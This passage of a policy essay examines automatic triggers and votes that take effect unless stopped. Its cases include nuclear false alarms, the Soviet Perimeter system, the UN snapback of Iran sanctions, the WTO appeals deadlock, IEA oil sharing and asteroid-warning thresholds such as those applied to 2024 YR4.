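The most serious of the four cases happened on 9 November 1979. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software simulating a Soviet attack, used to test computers, somehow got into the live display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The same attack appeared on screens at the other command centres. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would direct a nuclear war, but the President was not on board. Land-based missile crews went on the highest alert. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), it took six minutes to establish that satellite data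 did not confirm the attack.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. At 2.26 in the morning, a screen at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more.

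The duty officer sent the crews to their bombers to start the engines. Within minutes, officers at the command posts concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts. Two of the sensor systems also sent their data directly to every command post, bypassing the faulty equipment. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew were still following the procedure that the alarm had started.

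The duty officer's instructions were to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. This was an automatic trigger, although a person carried it out. The alert did little harm because the crews could switch the engines off again. Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent, since bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape. After a second alarm on 6 June, the Air Force told the duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct data under most conditions, and NORAD changed the format of its test messages.

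Officials blamed the chip, but *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, found that poor management and unsuitable computers had left the whole system short of what its mission required.

The senators were satisfied that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data, but one of these alarms is less reassuring. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report a Soviet attack, then called again to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. According to Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The second source of data, rather than Brzezinski's own judgment, caught the error. The National Security Archive dates the calls to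 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to June 1980.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer misread an unusual pattern of light in satellite data and reported several missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, found no fault in the equipment but saw no missiles in the satellite's pictures. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

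Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks this exaggerates the danger. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that several command centres stood between Petrov and any decision. At worst, Soviet leaders would have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch.

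The decision to wait probably did more to prevent a mistaken war than any one officer did. It protected the country against false alarms from every cause, including causes nobody had thought of. The Soviet Union had several false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station in the Far East ran a training exercise to impress a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. The radar's computer reported an attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Another command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed. In March 1979 a computer treated calibration data as a real American missile. Counting the NORAD alarm that November, simulated or test data had caused three false warnings in two years, which extra satellites would not have prevented.

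Petrov disbelieved the alarm because he thought that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and because he knew that the system was new and unreliable. Both reasons were sensible that night, but they would also have led him to dismiss a small real attack.

### Perimeter

If a country waits for explosions before responding, the first ones might kill everyone with the authority to respond. The Soviet Union addressed this risk with a system called Perimeter, which *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) dates to January 1985. It uses rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets fly over the country, they send the launch order directly to missiles in their silos, and the missiles fire without any action by their crews.

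According to Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, a protected command post may order a launch by itself only after the leaders have issued a preliminary command, which they normally do once the warning system has detected an attack. The post must also have lost contact with the leaders and have confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

An accident is much less likely to meet these conditions than to set off a satellite alarm. But the conditions are not independent. If the leaders had issued the preliminary command during a crisis, a single bomb in Moscow could both destroy the General Staff and provide the required explosion, whoever had planted it.

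Experts have disagreed about how automatic Perimeter is. Blair (1993) disclosed the system to the American public in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, calling it a doomsday machine that could launch thousands of warheads once the top commanders were dead. He added that a small team had to be present for certain mechanical steps. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes a 1985 memorandum in which a senior party official complained that the leadership had neglected a proposal for full automation. Under this proposal, the leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". No evidence suggests that the Soviet Union ever operated Perimeter that way.

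In September 2026 journalists publicised an article by Viktor Khalin, a retired general who had worked on Perimeter. He wrote that after its modernisation the system could operate in "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automatic mode, once the leaders had switched it on, the launch would need no further human decision. Podvig replies that this capability already existed in the 1980s. He also doubts that it matters much whether a circuit responds to a red light or an officer sees the light and turns a key.

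He is right if the officer always obeys the light. But he also recalls that in the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an alert order to about thirty Soviet command centres. Only one division obeyed it. The rest recognised the mistake, whereas an automatic circuit would have carried out the order at every centre.

Podvig worries more about automation at an earlier stage, when computers assess the warning data that leaders will act on. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises the related problem that people do not normally know how an AI system assessing this data reached its conclusion, so they cannot be certain that the conclusion is correct.

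Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* account in which two Soviet insiders said this was its purpose. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This restraint would work even if the system stayed secret, but deterrence requires the enemy to know about it, and the Soviet Union did not explain its procedures to the Americans.

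### People who react to the threshold

Missiles do not change course because somebody has set a threshold, but people may change their behaviour. China learned this within four trading days.

The circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016. On 4 January the index fell by 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. When it resumed, investors hurried to sell before a 7% fall could halt trading again, and the index reached that limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016) reports that on 7 January the exchanges closed for the day after 14 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

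The prospect of a trading halt can help to cause one, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who would otherwise wait until the afternoon to sell has to sell at once if trading might halt before then. Others do the same, and their sales push the price towards the threshold. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model of such a market in which prices become much more volatile as they near the threshold, making a halt more likely. Their data supported the model's predictions.

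The Chinese breaker did not cause the whole fall. A spokesman for the regulator said it "was not the main reason for the market slump", but that its negative effect had outweighed its positive one, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Chinese shares fell much further later that month without it. The most plausible explanation for the harm it did is the narrow gap between its two thresholds. American exchanges stop trading at falls of 7% and 13% and close for the day only at 20%, which leaves a much wider gap between the first halt and the closure.

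A government planning a violation can exploit a published threshold by staying just below it. Suppose the atomic authority counts each plant's plutonium once a year, with honest measurement errors that have a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, and a blockade follows if more than 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, are missing. An innocent host would set off the trigger about three times in 100,000 years. But a host that stole 5 kilograms a year would have a 71% chance of getting through five years undetected, and would then have 25 kilograms.

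The authority could add up the shortfalls over five years and apply the same threshold to the total. It would then almost certainly catch the thief, but the measurement errors add up too, so an innocent host would now face a blockade 3.7% of the time. No threshold prevents both problems, though more accurate measurement would reduce them.

An enemy of the host could also set off the trigger on purpose, by stealing the plutonium or disguising its own men as the host's soldiers. Or an attacker might cause false alarms until the owners stopped believing them. Hart and Goldwater were confident that the officers of June 1980 had recognised bad data, but they wondered whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack just after the false alarm.

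### Events outside the rule

The World Bank's pandemic insurance failed less visibly. The Bank set it up in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Investors bought bonds that paid high interest, but they would lose some or all of their money to poor countries if an outbreak passed certain thresholds. For Ebola, the thresholds included at least 250 deaths and at least 20 in a second country.

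The rule suited the West African epidemic, which had spread through three countries. The next large outbreak began in August 2018 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and killed nearly 2,300 people over two years. Only a few people died across the border in Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. The Bank sent about $60 million from a separate cash fund, which officials could release at their discretion.

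COVID-19 had spread to enough countries to meet one of the insurance's conditions, but the insurance could not pay until twelve weeks after the start of an outbreak, and only if the number of cases was growing fast enough. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The outbreak did not meet the last condition until mid-April, when there were already more than two million confirmed cases, and the insurance then paid out about $196 million. The delay protected investors from paying for outbreaks that would soon have died out, but it also meant that the money came too late to help contain COVID-19.

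People who draft automatic triggers tend to describe the last disaster they remember. A trigger for a missile shield might cover every known type of rocket but not a bomb in a ship's hold. Drafters can add a clause about "any comparable event", but somebody then has to judge what is comparable.

### The vote comes back

Owners who adopt a trigger still have to agree on the threshold, and they know whom each version would favour. The host of an atomic plant will want a high threshold and its neighbours a low one. Owners of other shared systems may disagree about how likely an asteroid impact must be, or how badly an AI model must do on a safety test, before they have to act. Owners benefit from having this argument early, when they have time and most of them do not yet know whether they will accuse another owner or be accused themselves.

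How to certify that a trigger event has happened is harder to settle in advance. Camera footage can show how many soldiers are at a plant, but not whether they have seized it or are guarding it, and Baruch never said who would decide. If the owners vote on this, the quota for certifying the event becomes the quota for acting on it. For example, if five owners require unanimity for an attack but let three of them certify the event that automatically triggers one, three votes are enough to launch it.

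Hart and Goldwater advised separating the officers who decide whether the country is under attack from those who decide how to respond. Officials at the time agreed that the two decisions called for different considerations and would both be made under extreme pressure. With an automatic trigger, deciding the facts also decides the response, so anyone who dislikes the response has a reason to dispute the facts.

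The IAEA board's finding against Iran in June 2025, passed by 19 votes to 3, carried no penalty. If it had automatically started a blockade, some of the eleven governments that abstained would probably have voted against it, even with the same evidence against Iran. If all eleven had done so and three supporters had also switched sides, the finding would have been defeated by 17 votes to 16.

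## Rules under which action follows unless a vote stops it

Owners can keep a vote but avoid some of the paralysis it causes by reversing the default. Ordinarily, nothing happens until enough owners approve. With the default reversed, an action that someone has started goes ahead unless enough owners vote to stop it. An owner with a veto can protect a violator under the ordinary rule by blocking punishment. Under the reversed rule, that owner would need enough votes to stop the punishment, and another owner with a veto could block the attempt.

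The effect of such a rule depends on how many votes it takes to stop the action. If any three of five owners can stop it, the rule works like an ordinary majority vote, provided that everyone votes. If stopping it takes four votes, two owners who favour the action can ensure it goes ahead, and if it takes all five, one can. In the earlier five-owner example, a rule that let one owner ensure an attack went ahead led to action on 67.2% of false threats.

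When stopping an action, rather than approving it, takes a fixed number of votes, an owner who abstains helps it go ahead.

### The steps in resolution 2231

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments did not want to lift UN sanctions if Russia or China could later block their return. The Security Council addressed this in resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal and had the support of all fifteen members, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

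Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the procedure, known as snapback:

1. A participant in the deal that accuses another of "significant non-performance" takes the complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, and a thirty-day clock starts.
3. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
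4. The Council votes on the draft, which needs nine votes and no veto.
5. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return when the thirty days are over, without another decision.

Britain, France and the United States could therefore each restore the sanctions alone, by sending the notice and then vetoing the draft. Germany could also send a notice, but it needed a permanent member to veto the draft or seven Council members to withhold their votes. In 1946 Baruch had demanded a punishment that no friend of the violator could veto. The procedure came close to that and required no change to the Charter.

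Russia and China gave up much less than Baruch had asked of the Soviet Union. They had voted for the old sanctions, so they knew exactly what might come back. The procedure applied to one country and was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The rule gave little protection against error, because no inspector or judge had to confirm that Iran had broken the deal. Mishra, in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports that Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, told the Council that a participant only had to give notice of an issue "that it believes constitutes significant non-performance". A mistake would also be hard to undo, because lifting the sanctions again would take nine votes and no veto, and the accuser might be a permanent member with the power to veto.

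### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to start snapback. It argued, in a document that the United Nations (2020) circulated, that resolution 2231 gave "the United States" a fixed legal right to do so. On this view, the 2018 withdrawal affected only a non-binding political arrangement, not the resolution.

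Most other Council members replied that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The Council's president took no action on the notice, and no draft came to a vote. In September the United States nevertheless announced that the sanctions had returned. Almost every other government continued to treat them as lifted, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

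The sanctions were to return unless the Council adopted a draft, so on paper, refusing to vote should not have helped Iran. The other members stopped the process by denying that the United States had started it. The wording of the resolution gave the American reading some support, but few governments accepted that a state could leave an agreement and keep the power to enforce it.

### Thirty days in 2025

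Britain, France and Germany (the E3) were still participants when inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites in the summer of 2025. They offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran let the inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They wanted to finish the procedure before October, when it would expire and Russia would take over the Council's presidency.

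The E3 (2025) sent their notice on 28 August, stating that each was "acting individually" as a participant, presumably so that an objection to one government's standing would not affect the other two. They cited a stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit.

The thirty days also served as a bargaining deadline. On 9 September Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on terms for resuming inspections, but the agreement set no dates, and nobody could have checked Iran's compliance before the thirty days ended. South Korea, which held the presidency, had introduced the required draft on 8 September but did not schedule a vote until the talks had stalled.

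In the Council's vote on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continued sanctions relief, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for talks. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that this proposal failed by the same vote, with the same countries on each side. The old sanctions returned on the night of 27 to 28 September.

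The reversed default decided the outcome, even though the first draft fell five votes short and would have failed without any veto. If restoring the sanctions had required a resolution, and all nine members who opposed relief had voted for it, the resolution would have had exactly the nine votes required, but Russia or China would have vetoed it. South Korea's delegate said he had abstained to encourage diplomacy, but his abstention did as much to bring the sanctions back as a vote against relief would have.

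### The dispute over whether it happened

After the second vote, the Russian delegate told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026) records Russia's reasons, which it gave at a meeting in March 2026. Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the procedure because they had broken the deal, by not delivering the economic benefits it promised Iran and by keeping sanctions they were supposed to lift in October 2023. It also argued that they had skipped the joint commission. If Russia is right, their notice was void, the vote of 19 September had no legal effect, and resolution 2231 expired on schedule. China agreed that the procedure was flawed, and Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions "null and void".

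The objection about the joint commission is more serious. The E3 opened that stage in January 2020, then suspended it, and relied on it five years later. Russia maintains that it never properly began. Britain and France reply that they followed the resolution, which requires only a notice from a participant. The argument about the Europeans' own breaches would bar almost every government from using such a procedure, because each side can usually list the other's violations by the time a deal breaks down.

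No court has ruled on the question. The UN Secretariat considered the sanctions back in force and restored the sanctions committee's website and list of targets, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia called this illegal because the Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. Nobody in the UN had acted on the American notice in 2020, but in 2025 the Secretariat's actions gave the E3's notice practical effect.

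### Obstruction after the sanctions returned

The reversed default applied only to restoring the sanctions. Running them takes further decisions, most of which Russia and China must agree to. The table draws mainly on Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

| Decision | What it needs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chair for the sanctions committee | Consensus | No agreement |
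| Sending the committee's report to the Council | Consensus | Russia and China objected in March 2026 |
| Updating the list of targets | Consensus | Russia and China apparently objected in April |
| Appointing the expert panel | Consensus | Russia and China rejected the candidates |
| Renewing the panel's mandate | Nine votes, no veto | Russia and China vetoed it in September |
| Holding a meeting on the sanctions | Nine votes | Passed 11 to 2 in March and in June |

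Russia and China lost only on decisions that neither could block alone. The veto of September 2026 ended an expert panel that had never had any members (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The committee survived because, unlike the panel, it has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*.

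Supporters of the sanctions have since looked for ways around the obstruction. In June Liberia suggested that the Secretariat temporarily report on the sanctions. After the veto, the Americans said they would stop trying to set up the panel and focus on getting a chair and an updated list, Anadolu Agency reports. By 1 October they were also pressing for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The Associated Press mentions a possible model, the monitoring team that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea and includes the United States and the E3.

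Britain insisted to the General Assembly that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every UN member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). Many governments do treat them as binding. The European Union restored its own matching sanctions within two days of snapback, and France told the Council in March 2026 that states from several regions had applied for exemptions, which they would not need if the sanctions had lapsed. But the states that matter most to Iran's arms trade behave differently. The American delegate accused Russia of breaching the restored embargo in 2026 by supplying Iran with attack helicopters.

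Snapback therefore ended the deadlock over whether to punish Iran, but the punishment did not work. Inspectors still cannot verify where the highly enriched uranium is. The sanctions may have made Iran less willing to admit them, although the bombing of its nuclear sites and the war of 2026 gave it stronger reasons to refuse.

### Inspections that only three quarters can stop

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a much milder action, an inspection, goes ahead unless a vote stops it. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The 41-seat Executive Council of the organisation that runs the convention has twelve hours to stop the inspection. Doing so takes a vote of three quarters of all its members, and is allowed only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's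 scope.

Stopping the inspection requires three quarters of the 41 members, or 31 votes. The accuser and the accused may not vote, so if both have seats, 31 of the other 39 members must vote against the inspection. Any nine of them could let it go ahead by abstaining. An accused state therefore needs far more support than it would under an ordinary rule, and a majority opposed to the inspection could protect a violator only if it were very large.

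A wrongful inspection does limited damage. The accused state loses some time and perhaps some secrets, though the convention lets it cover equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter. If the request was an abuse, the Executive Council can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection.

But in more than a quarter of a century, no state demanded such an inspection, although the United States repeatedly accused other members of violations. Inspectors may have to wait up to five days after notice to enter the site, which gives a guilty host time to clean up. Suppose a government is 60% sure that a site is illegal, and that inspectors find proof at half of all illegal sites. If it demanded an inspection, it would be vindicated 30% of the time and look like a false accuser the other 70%. The demand might also reveal how the government got its information, and the accused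 could demand an inspection in return. The convention removed the danger that a vote would block an inspection, but a government still has to be willing to ask for one.

### Trade rulings and the empty bench

A ruling in a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute takes effect unless every member present agrees to reject it, and the winner has no reason to do so. The same rule covers permission to retaliate with tariffs against a loser that does not comply. Under the earlier trade agreement, a ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the loser could block it. Governments have brought more than 600 disputes to the WTO since it opened in 1995.

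This almost completely ended the paralysis, but it left the members with no practical way to stop a bad ruling. The United States complained that the WTO's standing body of seven appeal judges was inventing obligations that governments had never accepted. In principle, three quarters of the members could have overruled the judges by adopting their own interpretation of the treaty, but they never did. Even if the United States exaggerated the judges' errors, a rule under which every ruling passes needs some means of correcting mistakes.

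The members still appointed judges by consensus. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every new appointment. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear an appeal. Since a ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, a losing government could now block one indefinitely by appealing. By blocking appointments, one member had restored the veto that losing governments used to have, although the rule on rulings had not changed.

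In 2020 the European Union and a group of other members set up their own appeal procedure, which binds only those who join. About 130 members have supported filling the empty seats, but a single objection is enough to stop an appointment.

### A measured shortage of oil

In 1974, sixteen oil-importing countries adopted a rule that triggered action automatically unless a vote stopped it. The year before, Arab exporters had cut off oil to the United States and the Netherlands, and other importers had been reluctant to share their own. The new agreement created the International Energy Agency and required its members to help one another in the next shortage.

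If the group's oil supply fell by 7% of normal consumption, each member had to cut its use by 7%, and the members would share the remaining oil. If supply fell by 12%, the required cut rose to 10%. A separate provision covered a single country that had lost more than 7% of its supply. Once the agency's staff found a shortage, governments would have a few days to check the figures. Sharing would then begin within fifteen days unless a special majority voted against it. Stopping it in a general shortage required 60% of the weighted votes and about three quarters of the countries. The United States, with roughly a third of the weighted votes, could not stop the sharing alone.

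Under the scheme, a country with plenty of oil could not refuse to share by withholding its vote, and exporters could no longer isolate one importer as easily. The scheme also let officials start the process based on figures, rather than leaving that decision to an aggrieved government. This should reduce false accusations, but it gave governments a reason to dispute the figures.

The sharing scheme's main weakness was that its trigger measured lost supply and ignored prices. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, the group's shortfall stayed below the 7% threshold, yet prices more than doubled as buyers competed for oil. Sweden asked for help under the provision for a single country, but the members dealt with its request informally. In the crises of 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022, they released oil from their emergency stocks by ordinary agreement, without using the sharing scheme. The trigger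 has a poor record, though the scheme may have encouraged governments to cooperate earlier by showing them what would follow if they did not.

### The power to start

If an action is hard to stop, the most valuable power is the power to start it. Suppose one of the five owners always wants an attack, whatever the evidence, and accuses an innocent state. If stopping the attack takes four votes, all four other owners must see that the accusation is false, and the attack goes ahead 59% of the time. If stopping it takes three votes, the attack goes ahead 18% of the time. Under ordinary unanimity, where all five must vote for the attack, it would go ahead 0.16% of the time.

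Owners can try to guard against false accusations by limiting who may start the process, but then they may fail to act on real threats. If only one of the five can start an attack, and that owner is an ally of the violator, no real threat from the violator will ever lead to action. Even an honest starter will miss one real threat in five, because each owner misjudges that many. The owners are better protected if any of them can start the process but stopping it is easier. If three votes can stop it, they miss only 2.7% of real threats even with one hostile owner among them, and they avoid most of that owner's false accusations.

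The Iranian case suggests that owners should also write down how a state loses the power to trigger the process. Resolution 2231 named the participants but did not specify what would happen if one of them left or broke its own promises, which was the central issue in both snapback disputes. Requiring an independent check on the accusation would also have helped. The IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 could have served as that check, but the resolution did not require the E3 to wait for it.

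The other common weakness is that a reversed default often covers one decision and leaves the rest under the old rule. Opponents can then keep the decision from taking effect by refusing to appoint the people who would carry it out. Owners can reverse the defaults for appointments too. A rule could have let the Secretary-General name a committee chair if the Council had not agreed on one within thirty days. If the WTO's judges had stayed in office until the members chose their successors, the United States could not have left the seats empty. But any member that liked the sitting judges could then have kept them there for life by blocking every replacement.

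Even if every decision takes effect unless a vote stops it, an unwilling state can still refuse to cooperate. A government that wins a trade case can use its permission to retaliate immediately, because it can raise its own tariffs without anyone's help. An arms embargo on Iran, however, depends on exporters complying, and the Security Council's vote of September 2025 gave it no means of inspecting a Russian cargo plane.

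## Shared defences against asteroids and missiles

Shared defences against asteroids and missiles protect many countries from a common danger, but their owners can usually also use them to attack. The two differ most in the time available to act. Astronomers may see an asteroid coming decades ahead, whereas a missile arrives within minutes.

### A defence that can be turned around

Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth might also be able to push a harmless one onto one. Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that this could make the defence more dangerous than the asteroids. They put the chance of a natural impact big enough to wreck civilisation at about one in 5,000 per century, and considered misuse by a tyrant, a fanatic or a careless technician much more likely.

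Astronomers then knew of about a hundred large asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, and only about one of them a century would come close enough for someone to divert it into the planet. Sagan and Ostro expected a full survey to find about 2,000, so an attacker might have to wait only a few years for a suitable one. Diverting 1991 OA, one of the best candidates, in 2070 would take nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons.

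They therefore favoured searching for asteroids, but not building the means to deflect them until someone found one on a collision course. Suppose a ready-made defence would stop every large impact, but nine times out of ten there would be enough warning to build one from scratch. Having it ready then prevents a catastrophe only once in 50,000 centuries. If the chance of equally harmful misuse is higher than one in 50,000 per century, the world is safer without a ready-made defence.

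Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* takes the opposite view. An asteroid is an awkward weapon compared with nuclear missiles, which can destroy an enemy's cities within hours. An asteroid may take years to arrive, astronomers in many countries can track it, and other states have time to deflect it or punish whoever sent it.

Aiming an asteroid at Earth is also harder than making it miss. A push along the asteroid's path changes how long it takes to go round the Sun, so the effect grows with time. As a rule of thumb, the displacement is three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push. Moving the asteroid by the radius of the Earth requires a change in speed of about 7 centimetres per second if it is pushed a year ahead, or 7 millimetres per second if it is pushed ten years ahead. An attacker whose asteroid would otherwise pass at the Moon's distance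 has to move it about sixty times as far.

Sagan and Ostro granted that many nations would be watching such an asteroid, and that steering it would take several explosions. But they doubted that anyone would pay to look for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away. The threat of punishment would also do little to deter the kind of ruler they feared, one who wanted everyone dead.

The danger depends heavily on the deflection method. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same collision would change the speed of a kilometre-wide asteroid by only about one three-hundredth as much. With enough warning, such spacecraft could deflect an asteroid that would destroy a city, but they could hardly redirect one large enough to end a civilisation. Owners who keep only these spacecraft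 ready, and wait to prepare nuclear devices until an asteroid requires them, avoid most of the danger that Sagan and Ostro described.

### When to warn and when to plan

Two groups endorsed by the United Nations prepare for asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and specialists who calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) lists their agreed thresholds.

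| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns governments | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Governments prepare on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning a space mission | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1% figure as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Most of these warnings will end in an all-clear, which is tolerable because a false warning only takes up some telescope time and causes a few weeks of anxiety. Preparing on the ground costs more and requires some idea of where the asteroid will fall, so its threshold is higher. The 20-metre limit reflects the surprising damage caused by an asteroid about 18 metres across that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

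### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The thresholds had their first real test in January 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Astronomers at first gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the planet on 22 December 2032, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a chronology prepared at NASA. On 27 January, three centres that calculate orbits independently, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and one in Italy, agreed that the chance had passed 1%.

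NASA alerted other American agencies, including the emergency agency FEMA, on the evening of 28 January. The next day IAWN sent its first formal warning outside an exercise to SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informed the UN's member states on 30 January. The warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gave a 1.3% probability of impact and a size of 40 to 90 metres. An impact would fall somewhere along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. The blast could cause damage up to 50 kilometres away.

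The probability of impact kept rising for three weeks, which is common even when an asteroid is going to miss. Astronomers know only a range of places where the asteroid could be on the day it might hit. If the range is a strip 1.3 million kilometres long, the Earth covers about 1% of it. New observations might shorten the strip to 410,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still inside, it then covers 3.1% of the strip. The probability falls sharply when the strip becomes too short to reach the Earth.

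On 4 February IAWN (2025) agreed to issue another notice if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in about April.

When SMPAG met on 5 and 6 February, the asteroid had passed the probability threshold for mission planning and probably the size threshold. But the group concluded that it was "too early to take immediate action", according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). Borzych explains that the thresholds are guidance rather than orders. NASA thought planning could wait until the asteroid faded from view without losing much time.

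NASA's estimate of the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, when the ESA centre's estimate was 2.8% and the Italian centre's was 2.3%. NASA's estimate fell below 1% within three days. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the probability at 0.004% and stated that the asteroid no longer posed a significant threat.

Waiting turned out well, but it would have done more harm if the asteroid had been on course to hit. NASA engineers later worked out that a spacecraft sent to examine it could in theory leave in December 2025 and arrive in February 2027. The engineer who led the analysis said nobody could currently prepare a mission that fast. Eight years of warning can therefore leave much less than eight years to decide, because a good launch date may come in the first year.

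When asteroid 2024 YR4 faded from view, it still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but a team found two brief opportunities to do so with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*). NASA (2026) announced on 5 March that the asteroid would miss the Moon by about 21,200 kilometres. A later study put the distance at 22,900 kilometres and ruled out any collision with Earth for the next hundred years (AAS Nova, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show*, 2026).

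The thresholds had not covered the Moon. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) of its February meeting records a decision that impacts anywhere other than Earth do not require a formal alert, though a threat to people in space might justify a stronger notice.

### Who may order a deflection

Crossing a threshold leads to letters, observations and plans. An automatic trigger suits these steps because they are cheap and governments can stop them at any time. Governments have agreed no rule for the next step, launching a mission to deflect the asteroid. In 2016, Drube and Harris asked where in the UN hierarchy governments could authorise a deflection (*Legal Issues in Planetary Defense*). In 2023, Byers, Boley and Hook still found no clear decision-making structure (*Planetary Defence Decision Tree*).

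SMPAG can only advise, and it decides by consensus, so a single space agency could hold up its recommendations. Byers and colleagues suggest that the other agencies could go on meeting without the one that objected. Ten agencies, including those of China, Russia and Japan, had not yet appointed a member to SMPAG's legal working group in October 2025, according to the *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

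The legal difficulty is greatest for nuclear devices, which may be the only means of moving a large asteroid at short notice. In a summary of the working group's conclusions, SMPAG (2021) lists three obstacles:

- The Outer Space Treaty forbids stationing nuclear weapons in space. The working group thought this covered a device meant for an asteroid, because its owner could also use it as a weapon.
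- The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids any nuclear explosion in space, whatever its purpose.
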